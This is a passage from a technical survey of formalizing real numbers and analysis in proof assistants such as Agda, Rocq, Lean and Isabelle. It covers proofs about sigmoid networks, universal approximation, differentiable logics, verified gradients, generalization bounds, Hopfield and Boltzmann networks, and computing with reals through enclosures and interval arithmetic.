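Agda's logic is constructive, and Brough (2026), in *Formalizing the Real Numbers in Homotopy Type Theory with Cubical Agda*, explains why each obvious construction of the reals is awkward there:

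- If a real number is a class of equivalent Cauchy sequences, the usual proof of completeness has to select one sequence from each of infinitely many classes, which requires a form of the axiom of choice.
- If a real number is a single Cauchy sequence, different sequences can represent the same number. The user then has to prove, for one function after another, that equivalent inputs give equivalent outputs.
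- If a real number is a Dedekind cut, it belongs to a higher level of Agda's hierarchy of types than the rationals do, and the user has to keep track of the levels throughout.

Brough avoids these problems with a definition that generates the reals and their limits together. The definition is written in Cubical Agda, an extension of Agda in which a type's definition can also declare some of its elements equal. It includes every rational, adds a limit for every family of ever closer approximations, and makes two reals equal if the distance between them is less than every positive rational. The development includes proofs of the laws of arithmetic and order but does not cover derivatives. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned detailed proof sketches into Agda proofs that needed only minor cleanup.

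Brough also describes an earlier library by Murray for ordinary Agda, which covers arithmetic, order and completeness. In April 2026, Molena and colleagues were still working towards integrals, the mean value theorem and trigonometric functions. So Agda users have real arithmetic, but none of the work Brough describes provides a finished theory of the exponential and its derivative, which a theorem about sigmoid networks would need.

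### A Lipschitz bound for the sigmoid

With a full library, the bound on the sigmoid takes seven steps, each of which uses a fact that Rocq and mathlib already contain.

| Step | Fact | Rocq | mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 1 + e^(−x) is not 0 | The exponential is positive | `exp_pos` | `Real.exp_pos` |
| 2. eˣ has derivative eˣ | Derivative of the exponential | `derivable_pt_lim_exp` | `Real.hasDerivAt_exp` |
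| 3. e^(−x) has derivative −e^(−x) | Chain rule | `derivable_pt_lim_comp` | `HasDerivAt.comp` |
| 4. σ′(x) = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))² | Quotient rule | `derivable_pt_lim_div` | `HasDerivAt.div` |
| 5. σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) | Laws of arithmetic | `field` | `field_simp` |
| 6. σ′(x) ≤ 1/4 | Squares are never negative | `Rle_0_sqr` | `sq_nonneg` |
| 7. σ(b) − σ(a) = σ′(c)(b − a) for some c | Mean value theorem | `MVT_cor2` | `exists_deriv_eq_slope` |

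Step 1 ensures that the quotient rule applies in step 4. Step 5 holds because 1 − σ(x) = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), and multiplying this by σ(x) gives the expression in step 4. Step 6 follows from the identity

1/4 − σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = (σ(x) − 1/2)² ≥ 0.

The formula in step 4 also shows that σ′(x) is positive, so |σ′(x)| ≤ 1/4. Step 7 applies to any a < b, because σ is differentiable everywhere and therefore continuous. Taking absolute values gives

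|σ(a) − σ(b)| ≤ |a − b|/4

for all real a and b.

Now consider a neuron that computes σ(3x₁ − 4x₂ + β) for some bias β. If each input changes by at most 0.02, the bias cancels, and by the triangle inequality the weighted sum changes by at most

3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.14.

The output therefore changes by at most 0.14/4 = 0.035, whatever the original inputs were. This bound is close to the best possible, since the output changes by about 0.03499 when the weighted sum goes from −0.07 to 0.07. Where the sigmoid is flatter, the actual change is much smaller than the bound. For example, if the weighted sum starts at 4, the output changes by less than 0.003.

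## What has been proved about networks and their training with these libraries?

The bound in the last section covers one sigmoid neuron. Researchers have used real analysis to prove much larger theorems about what networks can represent, how training works and how networks with feedback behave. Few of these theorems concern a particular trained network, and some could also have been proved with rational numbers.

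### Approximating any continuous function

Bryant and colleagues proved a universal approximation theorem in Isabelle for networks with one input and one hidden layer. They call a function σ sigmoidal if σ(x) tends to 0 as x goes to −∞ and to 1 as x goes to +∞. The theorem reads as follows. Let σ be bounded and sigmoidal, and let f be continuous on [a, b], with a < b. Then for every ε > 0 there are a positive integer N and a real w > 0 such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for all x in [a, b], where

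G(x) = f(a)·σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σₖ (f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁))·σ(w(x − xₖ)),

the sum runs from k = 2 to N + 1, and xₖ = a + (k − 1)(b − a)/N.

The points from x₁ = a to xₙ₊₁ = b, with n = N, divide the interval into N equal parts, and x₀ lies one step to the left of a. G is a network with N + 1 hidden neurons. When w is large, each neuron approximates a step from 0 to 1 at its point xₖ, and its output weight is the change in f between neighbouring points. For f(x) = x² on [0, 1] and N = 4, the steps at 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 have heights 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. Just below x = 1, the steps add up to only 9/16 while f is close to 1, so many more steps are needed to make the error small.

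For the proof, let F be the least upper bound of |f| on the interval and S that of |σ|, and set η = ε/(F + 2S + 2). Choose N so large that 1/N < η and f changes by less than η over two grid steps. Then choose w so large that every neuron at least one grid step away from x is within 1/N of its limit, 0 or 1. Now take x between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, and let L(x) be the value G would have if the neurons before xᵢ output exactly 1 and those after xᵢ₊₁ exactly 0. The error splits into two parts:

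- G differs from L by less than (1 + F)η. There are at most N idealised neurons in the sum, each with a weight below η and an error below 1/N, and the neuron at x₀ adds at most F/N.
- L differs from f by at most (1 + 2S)η. The weights of the neurons that are fully on add up to f(xᵢ₋₁), which is within η of f(x), and the two neurons at xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ add at most Sη each.

Together these are less than ε. (Near the left end of the interval, L needs a slightly different definition.)

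The Isabelle proof is about 1,350 lines long, and roughly two-thirds of them establish these two bounds. Special cases account for much of the length. For example, the theorem allows σ to be a step function. All the error terms in a sum can then be exactly 0, so an argument that needs a strict inequality fails.

Bryant and colleagues also had to add lemmas to Isabelle's library to restate limits at infinity with an ε and an N. Their theory of the sigmoid σ includes a formula for every derivative as a polynomial in σ, such as σ″ = σ − 3σ² + 2σ³. The approximation theorem uses only the two limits and the boundedness of σ, not these derivatives.

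The proof uses completeness to show that f is uniformly continuous. When f is already known to be uniformly continuous, rational numbers are enough. One can take σ(z) = max(0, min(1, z)), which is sigmoidal, maps rationals to rationals and is a difference of two ReLUs.

Bryant and colleagues describe their proof as constructive. The theorem itself only asserts that N and w exist, but the proof contains a recipe for them if one knows bounds on f and σ and a Lipschitz constant for f. They work it out by hand for

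f(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.3·sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x)

on [0, 1] with ε = 0.01, and get N = 6,925 and w ≈ 61,237. They point out that fewer neurons might do. With ReLU, 40 are enough: joining the values of f at 0, 1/40, 2/40, …, 1 with straight lines gives an error of at most 0.0084. The theorem is about what some network can represent, so it gives no guarantee that training finds such a network.

### Turning a requirement into a loss function

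A network trained only on examples often fails conditions such as robustness. To address this, the condition can be included in the loss function that training minimises. A differentiable logic does this by giving each formula a number instead of true or false, with higher numbers meaning "closer to true". In 2024 Affeldt and colleagues formalised six such logics in Rocq. Four of them, Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logic, come from fuzzy logic and use values from 0 to 1. The other two, DL2 and STL, come from work on machine learning.

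Take standard robustness for a network with two outputs. Let d₁ and d₂ be the sizes of the changes in the outputs when the input moves from x̂ to x, and require

d₁ ≤ 0.2 and d₂ ≤ 0.2.

DL2 translates a ≤ b as −max(a − b, 0), which is 0 if the inequality holds and otherwise the negative of the amount by which a exceeds b. It translates "and" as addition. For the formula "d₁ ≤ 0.2 and d₂ ≤ 0.2", if d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0.3, the two inequalities translate to −0.3 and −0.1, which add up to −0.4. The loss is then 0.4, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

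The other logics use different formulas. STL translates a ≤ b as b − a, and the fuzzy logics use 1 − max((a − b)/(a + b), 0) when a and b are positive. For "and", Gödel logic takes the minimum, product logic multiplies, and STL uses a weighted average built from exponentials, with a parameter ν that is 1 in this table:

| Logic | d₁ ≤ 0.2 | d₂ ≤ 0.2 | Both | Both, after d₂ falls to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
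| Gödel | 0.571 | 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Product | 0.571 | 0.800 | 0.457 | 0.508 |
| DL2 | −0.300 | −0.100 | −0.400 | −0.350 |
| STL | −0.300 | −0.100 | −0.2505 | −0.2486 |

In Gödel logic, reducing d₂ has no effect on the total, so the gradient does not steer training towards reducing it. The shadow-lifting condition is meant to rule this out. It requires the derivative of an "and" with respect to each part to be positive wherever all the parts have the same non-zero value. The minimum fails this condition because it has no derivative at those points.

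#### Shadow-lifting and L'Hôpital's rule

MathComp-Analysis had no partial derivatives, so Affeldt and colleagues defined them first. For an "and" with M + 1 parts, the derivative is 1 in DL2 and p^M in product logic, and both proofs are short. The proof for STL is harder. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed STL, had sketched one on paper, but only for positive values, and STL uses a different formula when the smallest value is negative. The Rocq development covers both formulas.

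The second formula leads to this calculation. Start with M + 1 parts equal to p, and change one of them to p + h, with h slightly below 0. Writing s for νh/(p + h), the change in the whole divided by h is

eˢ/(M + eˢ) + M((p + h)e^(−h/(p + h)) − p)/(h(M + eˢ)).

The first term tends to 1/(M + 1). In the second, the numerator and the denominator both tend to 0. L'Hôpital's rule deals with such quotients by replacing the numerator and the denominator with their derivatives. Here these tend to 0 and M + 1, so the second term tends to 0 and the whole derivative is 1/(M + 1). (The definition of the derivative would also settle this particular limit, because the second term is a difference quotient divided by M + eˢ.)

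MathComp-Analysis lacked L'Hôpital's rule, so Affeldt and colleagues proved it from Cauchy's mean value theorem. Their 2024 statement required both functions to be 0 at the point where the limit is taken. The statement in the journal version, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), requires only that they tend to 0 there, and it is now part of the library. While formalising the proof in Rudin's textbook, they noticed that it relies on the unstated assumption that the functions have been given the value 0 at the end of the interval.

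L'Hôpital's rule is false over the rationals. For each integer n, let f(x) = 2⁻ⁿ for the rationals x between √2·2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ and √2·2⁻ⁿ. This defines f at every positive rational, and its derivative is 0 everywhere because it jumps only at irrational points. As x tends to 0, so does f(x), and the quotient of the derivatives of f(x) and x is always 0, so the rule would imply that f(x)/x tends to 0. But f(x)/x always lies between 0.7 and 1.42.

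The Rocq definition of shadow-lifting covers only p > 0, but DL2's values are never positive. The lemma printed in 2024 for STL's second formula also assumes p > 0, although STL uses that formula only when the smallest value is negative. The conclusions still hold, because DL2's derivative is 1 everywhere and the calculation above also works for negative p.

#### Soundness

The 2024 paper calls a logic sound if every formula it gives the value "true" is true in ordinary logic, and likewise for "false". Łukasiewicz logic is not sound, because it gives "1 = 3" the value 1 − 2/4 = 1/2 and translates "or" as addition capped at 1, so "1 = 3 or 1 = 3" gets the value 1, which means true. Yager logic generalises Łukasiewicz logic and is not sound either. An earlier proof on paper, by some of the same researchers, had treated Yager logic as sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics, and the attempt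 to formalise that proof revealed the mistake.

The soundness theorem excludes negation for DL2 and STL. STL negates a formula by changing the sign of its value, so "3 = 3" and its negation both have the value 0. If 0 counts as true, both are true. Excluding 0 from the true values would create a point where the loss has no derivative.

The 2026 paper proves a different result, which it also calls soundness. It gives rules for deriving formulas in several of the logics, including new rules for DL2, and shows that every derivation respects the numerical values. It also redefines some of the connectives and leaves the relation to ordinary logic for future work, so the 2024 result has no full counterpart for the new definitions.

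Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that if a differentiable logic's "and" has shadow-lifting, it cannot be both associative and idempotent ("A and A" has the same value as A). DL2's "and" is not idempotent, because it counts a repeated violation twice, and STL's is not associative. Affeldt and colleagues proved that, for positive values, STL's "and" tends to the minimum as ν grows. The minimum is associative and idempotent but lacks shadow-lifting.

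The development grew from 4,281 lines in 2024 to 9,372 in 2026. Rational numbers would have been enough for much of it. DL2, Gödel logic and product logic use only arithmetic and comparisons, and the derivatives of sums and products are simple algebra. But STL needs the exponential, and Yager logic needs roots. None of the theorems concerns a trained network. Even for a sound logic, a perfect score at one input x proves the condition only at x. Robustness requires the condition throughout the ball, so the network still has to be verified after training.

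### Gradients that are right on average

Training software can compute the wrong gradient without anyone noticing, because bad data or a poorly chosen model causes similar symptoms. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) built a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved its gradients correct.

They introduce the method with softplus, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer enters 1/(1 + eˣ) as its derivative. The attempted proof reduces to the goal

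1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which is false in general. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also supplies the repair.

Certigrad handles models in which some steps are random. Its main theorem is that the average of the computed gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. Suppose the loss is (θ + u)², where θ is a weight and u is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss is θ² + 1, with gradient 2θ. The system computes 2(θ + u) for one draw. At θ = 1 and u = 1/2 this is 3 instead of 2, but the error, 2u, averages to 0 over all draws.

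This depends on exchanging a derivative with an integral, which is not always allowed. If the loss is 1 when θ + u > 0 and 0 otherwise, its derivative is 0 for every draw except u = −θ. But the average loss is the probability that u > −θ, which does depend on θ and has gradient 0.399 at θ = 0. The theorem therefore has preconditions:

- the graph that describes the model is well formed;
- the necessary derivatives exist, whatever the random draws turn out to be;
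- the integrals in the statement exist;
- the derivative can move inside each of them.

Selsam and colleagues discovered the first two preconditions while constructing the proof. Read literally, the second excludes a ReLU whose input can be exactly 0. A tactic checks the preconditions for specific models, and the researchers used it on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate similar data.

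For Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues assumed the real numbers, the integral and the basic rules for gradients as axioms instead of building on an analysis library. They warn that one careless axiom can make the whole system inconsistent. For example, if x/x = 1 holds without the condition x ≠ 0, then 0 = 0·1 = 0·(0/0) = (0·0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Their first draft left out conditions about integrability, and they repaired the axioms after finishing the main proof. The repair added preconditions to the theorem but required no change to the program. With mathlib, much of what they assumed could now be proved. George and colleagues have since proved a theorem about automatic differentiation for TorchLean.

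Certigrad could not have used rational numbers, because the normal distribution involves e and π, and the theorem is about derivatives of integrals. Certigrad is closer to working software than the results above, since the program in the proof is also the one that runs. To run it, however, Selsam and colleagues replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers and the matrix operations with Eigen, an unverified C++ library. They acknowledge that the first replacement "technically invalidates the specification". On images of handwritten digits, the autoencoder's loss fell as fast as in Google's TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7% longer.

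### Accuracy on new data

In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart presented MLCert, a Coq development about how well a network will do on unseen data. It treats the weights as bit strings, but its probability bounds are real-valued. If m examples are drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, the probability that one fixed network's accuracy on those examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²m).

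Training picks the network after seeing the examples, so a bound for one fixed network doesn't apply to the result. This is where the bits help. If the weights occupy K bits, there are at most 2ᴷ possible networks, and adding up their individual probabilities gives

2ᴷ·e^(−2ε²m)

as a bound on the probability that any of them looks better than it is by more than ε. With weights in the real numbers, there would be infinitely many networks and no such sum.

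With 60,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if K is at most 432. But the digit-recognising network has 101,770 weights and biases, which take more than three million bits at 32 bits each. If the examples are a test set that played no part in training, the bound for one network applies. With 10,000 test examples, the probability of overestimating the accuracy by more than 2 percentage points is then at most e⁻⁸, about 0.0003.

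A weaker version needs only rational numbers. Chebyshev's inequality, which has an elementary proof, bounds the same probability by 1/(4ε²m), or 1/16 for the test set. Multiplied by 2ᴷ, this bound soon becomes useless as K grows, so the result about training depends on the exponential.

Of the theorems in this section, MLCert's comes closest to describing a deployed network. The theorem treats the network only as a function from inputs to labels, so rounding does not invalidate it as long as the function in the theorem is the one that runs. The two could differ, because MLCert imports models with an unverified Python script, as Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) note in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*. The theorem also guarantees only average accuracy on inputs from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

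### Networks with feedback

Cipollina and colleagues used Lean and mathlib to study networks whose neurons feed back into each other. In a Hopfield network, each neuron has state 1 or −1, and the connection between two neurons has the same weight in both directions. Updating a neuron sets its state to 1 if the weighted sum of the other neurons' states is at least its threshold, and to −1 otherwise. The network can store patterns as stable states, which no update changes.

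The main theorem states that updating one neuron at a time leads to a stable state after finitely many steps. The proof assigns each state an energy,

E = −Σ wᵤᵥsᵤsᵥ + Σ θᵤsᵤ,

where the first sum runs over pairs of neurons, sᵤ is the state of neuron u and θᵤ its threshold. A change of state either lowers the energy, or leaves it unchanged and turns a −1 into a 1. The network can therefore never return to a state it has left, and there are only 2ⁿ states for n neurons. If the updates go through the neurons in a fixed cycle, at most n·2ⁿ of them are needed.

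The formalisation revealed a missing condition in the usual textbook statement. In a network of three neurons with all weights 1, all thresholds 0 and the state (1, 1, −1), the first two neurons each receive 1 − 1 = 0 and stay at 1. The third receives 2 and would switch to 1, so the state is not stable, but it never changes if only the first two neurons are updated. The Lean theorem therefore requires a fair order of updates, in which every neuron is updated again no matter how many steps have passed.

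None of this needs real numbers. Cipollina and colleagues define the network over any strictly ordered ring, which includes the integers and the rationals, and this part of their development is executable. They run it on a network of four neurons that stores two patterns.

Boltzmann machines make the updates random. The states are now 0 and 1, and a neuron becomes 1 with probability

1/(1 + e^(ΔE/T)),

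where ΔE is the energy with the neuron at 1 minus the energy with it at 0, and T > 0 is a parameter called the temperature. This is a sigmoid, so with rational energies and a rational temperature the probability is irrational unless ΔE = 0. The network no longer settles into one state. Cipollina and colleagues prove that exactly one probability distribution over the states is left unchanged by the updates, and that it gives each state a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). They also prove the two conditions under which a standard theorem on Markov chains guarantees convergence to this distribution from any starting state.

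The proof of uniqueness uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem about matrices with non-negative entries, which mathlib lacked. Proving that theorem involves maximising a function that is not continuous, so the ordinary extreme value theorem doesn't apply. The proof shows instead that the function is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point can jump above nearby values but not below them, which is enough for a maximum to exist. The development has about 16,000 lines, including 5,400 for the Perron–Frobenius theorem, 4,600 for the Boltzmann machines and 2,000 for the Hopfield networks.

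Even here, the rationals would have been enough in special cases. For example, if two neurons have weight 1 between them and thresholds 0, the energy is −1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. If e^(1/T) = 2, the four states then have probabilities 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. At this temperature, whenever the energies are whole numbers, every update has a rational probability, and the unchanging distribution solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. The results about arbitrary temperatures and about learning, however, need the reals. One of them shows that a standard learning rule, applied to a single pattern, follows the gradient of the logarithm of that pattern's probability.

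These theorems describe the models, not a deployed system. Cipollina and colleagues suggest using the Hopfield part as a specification for verifying a faster implementation. The Boltzmann part produces no executable code, because it relies on mathlib's classical real numbers.

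## How can a proof assistant compute with real numbers?

Lean cannot run the Boltzmann machines of the last section, because their probabilities belong to mathlib's type of real numbers. For the same reason, it cannot run any sigmoid network defined over that type, even on the input 1. Lean can still prove that σ(1) lies between 0.73 and 0.74 by calculating with rational numbers and using theorems that place the real number between them.

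### Why a real number doesn't evaluate to digits

If a user asks Lean to evaluate 2 + 3 in the real numbers, it prints the label `Real.ofCauchy` and the first terms of a Cauchy sequence, 5, 5, 5, and so on. These terms don't show that the sum is 5, because a Cauchy sequence can settle down arbitrarily late. It could start with a million 5s and still converge to 6. Comparisons between reals don't run. In the online thread *Real.ofCauchy issue + understanding of uncomputable* (2024), Jireh Loreaux explains that mathlib decides whether a < b by the law of excluded middle, which guarantees that one answer is right but gives no method for finding it. Rocq's standard reals have the same limitation because their construction relies on an axiom that no program implements.

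Imperial College London's *An introduction to the real numbers* gives the usual workaround, which is to prove bounds on a real number instead of evaluating it. For example, Lean can't evaluate √2, but one can prove that 1.41421356 < √2 < 1.41421357 by squaring both bounds and comparing the results with 2.

A sequence with a modulus is more useful, since the modulus gives how far along the sequence we must go for a given accuracy. But no algorithm can decide whether two such numbers are equal. For any program, let x be 2⁻ⁿ if the program stops at step n, and 0 if it never stops. We can compute x to within 2⁻ᵏ by running the program for k steps. If it has stopped by then, we know x exactly, and if it hasn't, 0 is close enough. An algorithm that decided whether x = 0 would therefore decide whether the program ever stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

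Inequality is easier to confirm than equality. If two real numbers differ, close enough approximations will eventually show it. If they are equal, the approximations keep getting closer to each other and the search for a difference never ends.

### Approximations on demand

A constructive real number is a program that takes a desired accuracy and returns a rational approximation at least that accurate. In Meiburg's *Discussion* (2025), another thread among Lean users, Mario Carneiro suggests representing a real number x by integers a(n) that lie within 1 of 2ⁿx. For √2, a(10) can be 1448, which puts √2 within 1/1024 of 1448/1024.

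Arithmetic on these numbers works backwards from the accuracy of the result. To get x + y to within 1/1000, the program computes x and y to within 1/2000 each. To compute 1/x, it first needs a positive lower bound on |x|, because 1/x is very sensitive to errors when x is near 0. For the sigmoid, 1 always works as this bound, since the denominator 1 + e^(−x) is greater than 1. To compute a sigmoid network's output to a given accuracy, the program therefore needs more precise values at each earlier layer, back to the inputs.

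In the thread, Bas Spitters, who worked on constructive reals in Rocq, contrasts this with iRRAM, a library that computes forwards. It runs the whole calculation with intervals in single precision, and starts again in double precision if the resulting interval is too wide. He also reports that his own implementation became much faster when it used only fractions whose denominators are powers of two.

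Carneiro and Eric Wieser would like mathlib to adopt a definition of the reals that can be used for computation. Spitters points out that Rocq already starts from constructive reals and adds excluded middle to get the classical theorems. Alex Meiburg is sceptical, because a definition that makes proofs easy is rarely the one that makes calculation fast. He prefers to keep mathlib's reals and attach programs to the individual numbers that can be computed.

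### ComputableReal

Meiburg's Lean package ComputableReal computes with real numbers by bounding them with rationals. For an expression such as √(2 + √3), it builds a sequence of lower bounds and a sequence of upper bounds, and proves that both converge to the expression's value. Each lower bound has to be below that value. Meiburg first required only that it be below the matching upper bound, which would have allowed 3.2 as a "lower bound" for π when the upper bound was 3.5.

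To compare two numbers, the package refines the bounds on their difference until both have the same sign. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, includes the example

|√3 − 2e/π| < 0.002,

which it proves with one command. The statement is about mathlib's ordinary real numbers, although the calculation uses only fractions. The package supports exp and tanh, so it can handle sigmoids too, while logarithms, sine and cosine are still on its to-do list.

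It proves 2 + 5 = 14/2 at once because the bounds on both sides are exact. But it runs forever on √2 − √2 = 0, because the lower bounds stay below 0 and the upper bounds stay above it. Hassany, in a student report on the package, calls this the package's biggest flaw. No change to the package could fix it for all computable reals, although an algebra tactic proves this equation immediately.

The command in these examples, `native_decide`, compiles the comparison to machine code and accepts the answer. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the user has to trust Lean's compiler as well. Kevin Buzzard objects in Meiburg's thread that he cannot use such theorems, because `native_decide` makes it easy to prove false statements. The related command `decide` leaves the calculation to the kernel, but the kernel doesn't unfold a loop that might never end. Carneiro suggests limiting the loop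 to a fixed number of steps. If the loop finds the answer within that limit, the kernel can check it, and Meiburg reports that this worked on small examples.

ComputableReal evaluates particular numbers. It cannot use an assumption about a variable, even one as simple as x = 3, so it can check a network's output at one input but not its robustness over a ball of inputs.

### An enclosure of σ(1)

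An enclosure is an interval with exactly represented ends that provably contains a real number. To find one for σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)), start with the series

e^(−1) = 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 − 1/120 + 1/720 − …

From the second term on, the terms alternate in sign and shrink in size. If we stop after subtracting a term, the rest of the series is positive, because it starts with a positive term and each later pair of terms takes away less than it needs to cancel it. If we stop after adding a term, the rest is negative. Stopping at −1/120 and at +1/720 therefore gives

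11/30 < e^(−1) < 53/144.

Adding 1 gives 41/30 < 1 + e^(−1) < 197/144. Taking reciprocals of positive numbers reverses the order, so

144/197 < σ(1) < 30/41.

In decimals, σ(1) is between 0.73096 and 0.73171. To prove σ(1) > 0.73, the proof assistant only has to check that 144/197 > 73/100, or 14,400 > 14,381.

Every number in this calculation is rational, but the conclusion is about a real number. Theorems in the analysis library connect the two by showing that the series converges to e^(−1), that consecutive partial sums lie on opposite sides of the limit, and that taking reciprocals reverses order. Once these theorems are proved, each new enclosure takes only arithmetic on fractions.

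The interval above is too wide to settle whether σ(1) > 0.731. Two more terms of the series improve it to

5760/7879 < σ(1) < 280/383,

and the lower end is now just above 0.731. For a single sigmoid at a rational input, such refinement always settles a comparison with a rational number. The two can be equal only at input 0, where the sigmoid is exactly 1/2. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026), in *FloatLib*, use the same idea in Lean to round exponentials and logarithms correctly. They refine rational enclosures until these exclude the boundary between two possible answers, and treat exp(0) = 1 and log(1) = 0 separately.

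Large exponents need an extra step, because the terms of the series grow before they shrink. One option is to take powers of bounds already found. For example, since e^(−1) lies between 11/30 and 53/144, e^(−8) lies between (11/30)⁸ and (53/144)⁸. *A family of integrals for π with the symmetry z ↦ 2/z* (2026) includes a Lean proof that e^10.540357 is at least 37,811. The proof starts from mathlib's bounds 2.7182818283 < e < 2.7182818286 and uses Taylor polynomials, which are partial sums like the ones above.

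### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic extends this from one input to a range of inputs. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then

- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d];
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c];
- xy lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

To bound an increasing function such as the sigmoid on an interval, it is enough to bound its values at the two endpoints. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then σ(x) is between 1/2, which is σ(0), and 30/41, which is slightly more than σ(1).

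CoqInterval, a library for Rocq, automates such proofs. The user states a bound on a real expression, and the library's `interval` tactic evaluates the expression with intervals inside Rocq. A theorem proved in advance guarantees that the resulting interval contains the real value. The endpoints are floating-point numbers, which stay short where exact fractions would keep growing. The lower endpoint is rounded down and the upper endpoint is rounded up. The library can use the processor's floating-point arithmetic for speed, but then the user also has to trust Rocq's axioms about that arithmetic.

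Lean users have several partial substitutes. *DSLean* (2026) provides a tactic that sends a question to Gappa, an external interval solver, and translates Gappa's Rocq proof into a Lean proof, so the result doesn't depend on Gappa being correct. The tactic covers ordinary arithmetic but not the exponential, which needs other lemmas. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) needed far more calculation, and describes Lean as not designed for interval arithmetic on that scale. It uses Lean for the logic of the proof and computes the numerical bounds outside Lean with the library Arb. The final result therefore depends on Arb being correct, much as the proof about the car in a crosswind depends on Marabou.

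### Why intervals widen from neuron to neuron

Suppose a first neuron outputs h = σ(1) and a second computes σ(40h − 29). The first enclosure above puts h in an interval of width 0.00074. The second neuron's weight multiplies this width by 40, so its input lies between 47/197 and 11/41, or roughly 0.239 and 0.268. The sigmoid then shrinks the width by about a factor of 4, because its slope is at most 1/4. The output lies between 0.5593 and 0.5667, an interval ten times as wide as h's. Several such layers in a row would make the result useless, but this widening is simple to counter by computing more terms of the series. Two more terms make the first interval over fifty times narrower.

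More terms don't help when a quantity appears twice. Let the input x range over [−1, 1], let h = σ(x), and let the second neuron receive x as well as h, as happens in networks with skip connections. Its output is σ(z), where

z = 8h − 2x − 4.

Since σ(−1) = 1 − σ(1), h is between 11/41 and 30/41, so 8h − 4 is between −76/41 and 76/41. The term −2x is between −2 and 2. Adding these ranges with interval arithmetic bounds z between −3.86 and 3.86, which allows outputs from about 0.02 to 0.98.

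z actually stays between −0.153 and 0.153, and the output between 0.46 and 0.54. z could reach 3.86 only if h were at its largest when x is −1, but h is at its smallest there. Interval arithmetic loses this connection between h and x because it keeps only a separate range for each quantity.

One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. On a piece of length 1/10, 8h and 2x each vary by at most 1/5, so the computed range of z is at most about 2/5 wide. With twenty pieces, the bound falls from 3.86 to about 0.31. The bound is worst on the two end pieces. For x between 0.9 and 1, interval arithmetic shows only that z is at least 8σ(0.9) − 6, or about −0.31. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of ten inputs into twenty pieces produces 20¹⁰ boxes, about ten trillion.

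Bounding the derivative works better here. The derivative of z is 8σ′(x) − 2, which is never positive because σ′(x) ≤ 1/4. So z never increases as x rises, and its extreme values are at the two ends of the interval. At x = 1, z equals 8σ(1) − 6, which is greater than −30/197 (about −0.1523) by the first enclosure. The value at x = −1 is the same with the opposite sign. CoqInterval can split intervals and bound derivatives automatically. TorchLean passes bounds through whole networks.

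### What an algorithm can decide

Enclosures prove inequalities that hold by some margin. A decision procedure does more, since it halts on every statement in some formal language and correctly determines whether the statement is true. Whether such a procedure exists depends on what the statements can contain.

| Real arithmetic with | Is there a decision procedure? |
|---|---|
| Addition and comparison | Yes, and it is fast for a single system of inequalities |
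| Multiplication as well | Yes, but it can be extremely slow |
| The exponential function as well | Yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true, otherwise unknown |
| Sine and the constants π and log 2 as well | No |

This doesn't contradict the argument about programs that may never stop. A formula built from sums and products cannot describe an arbitrary program, and a decision procedure works on the formula itself instead of using approximations.

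The linear case covers ReLU networks, and linear certificates let a simple program check the answers. Tarski showed how to remove "there is an x" from a formula about polynomials. For example, some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0. Repeating this removes all the variables and leaves comparisons between known numbers. Desmartin and colleagues report that the solver Z3 uses a later method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so it is of little use for a network with hundreds of neurons.

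Tarski also asked whether there is a decision procedure for arithmetic with the exponential function, and the question has been open since the 1950s. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) lists neural network verification among the many fields that rely on their result.

Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, state the conjecture as follows. Suppose a linear combination of the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ with rational coefficients is 0 only when all the coefficients are 0. Then z₁, …, zₙ and their exponentials include at least n algebraically independent numbers, meaning that no non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients equals 0 when evaluated at them.

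Two neurons are enough to show why this matters. Let h = σ(1) = e/(1 + e), let the second neuron output σ(wh + b) with rational w and b, where w isn't 0, and ask whether the output exceeds a rational number p between 0 and 1. Refining enclosures answers the question unless the output is exactly p. That would mean

we/(1 + e) + b = ln q, where q = p/(1 − p).

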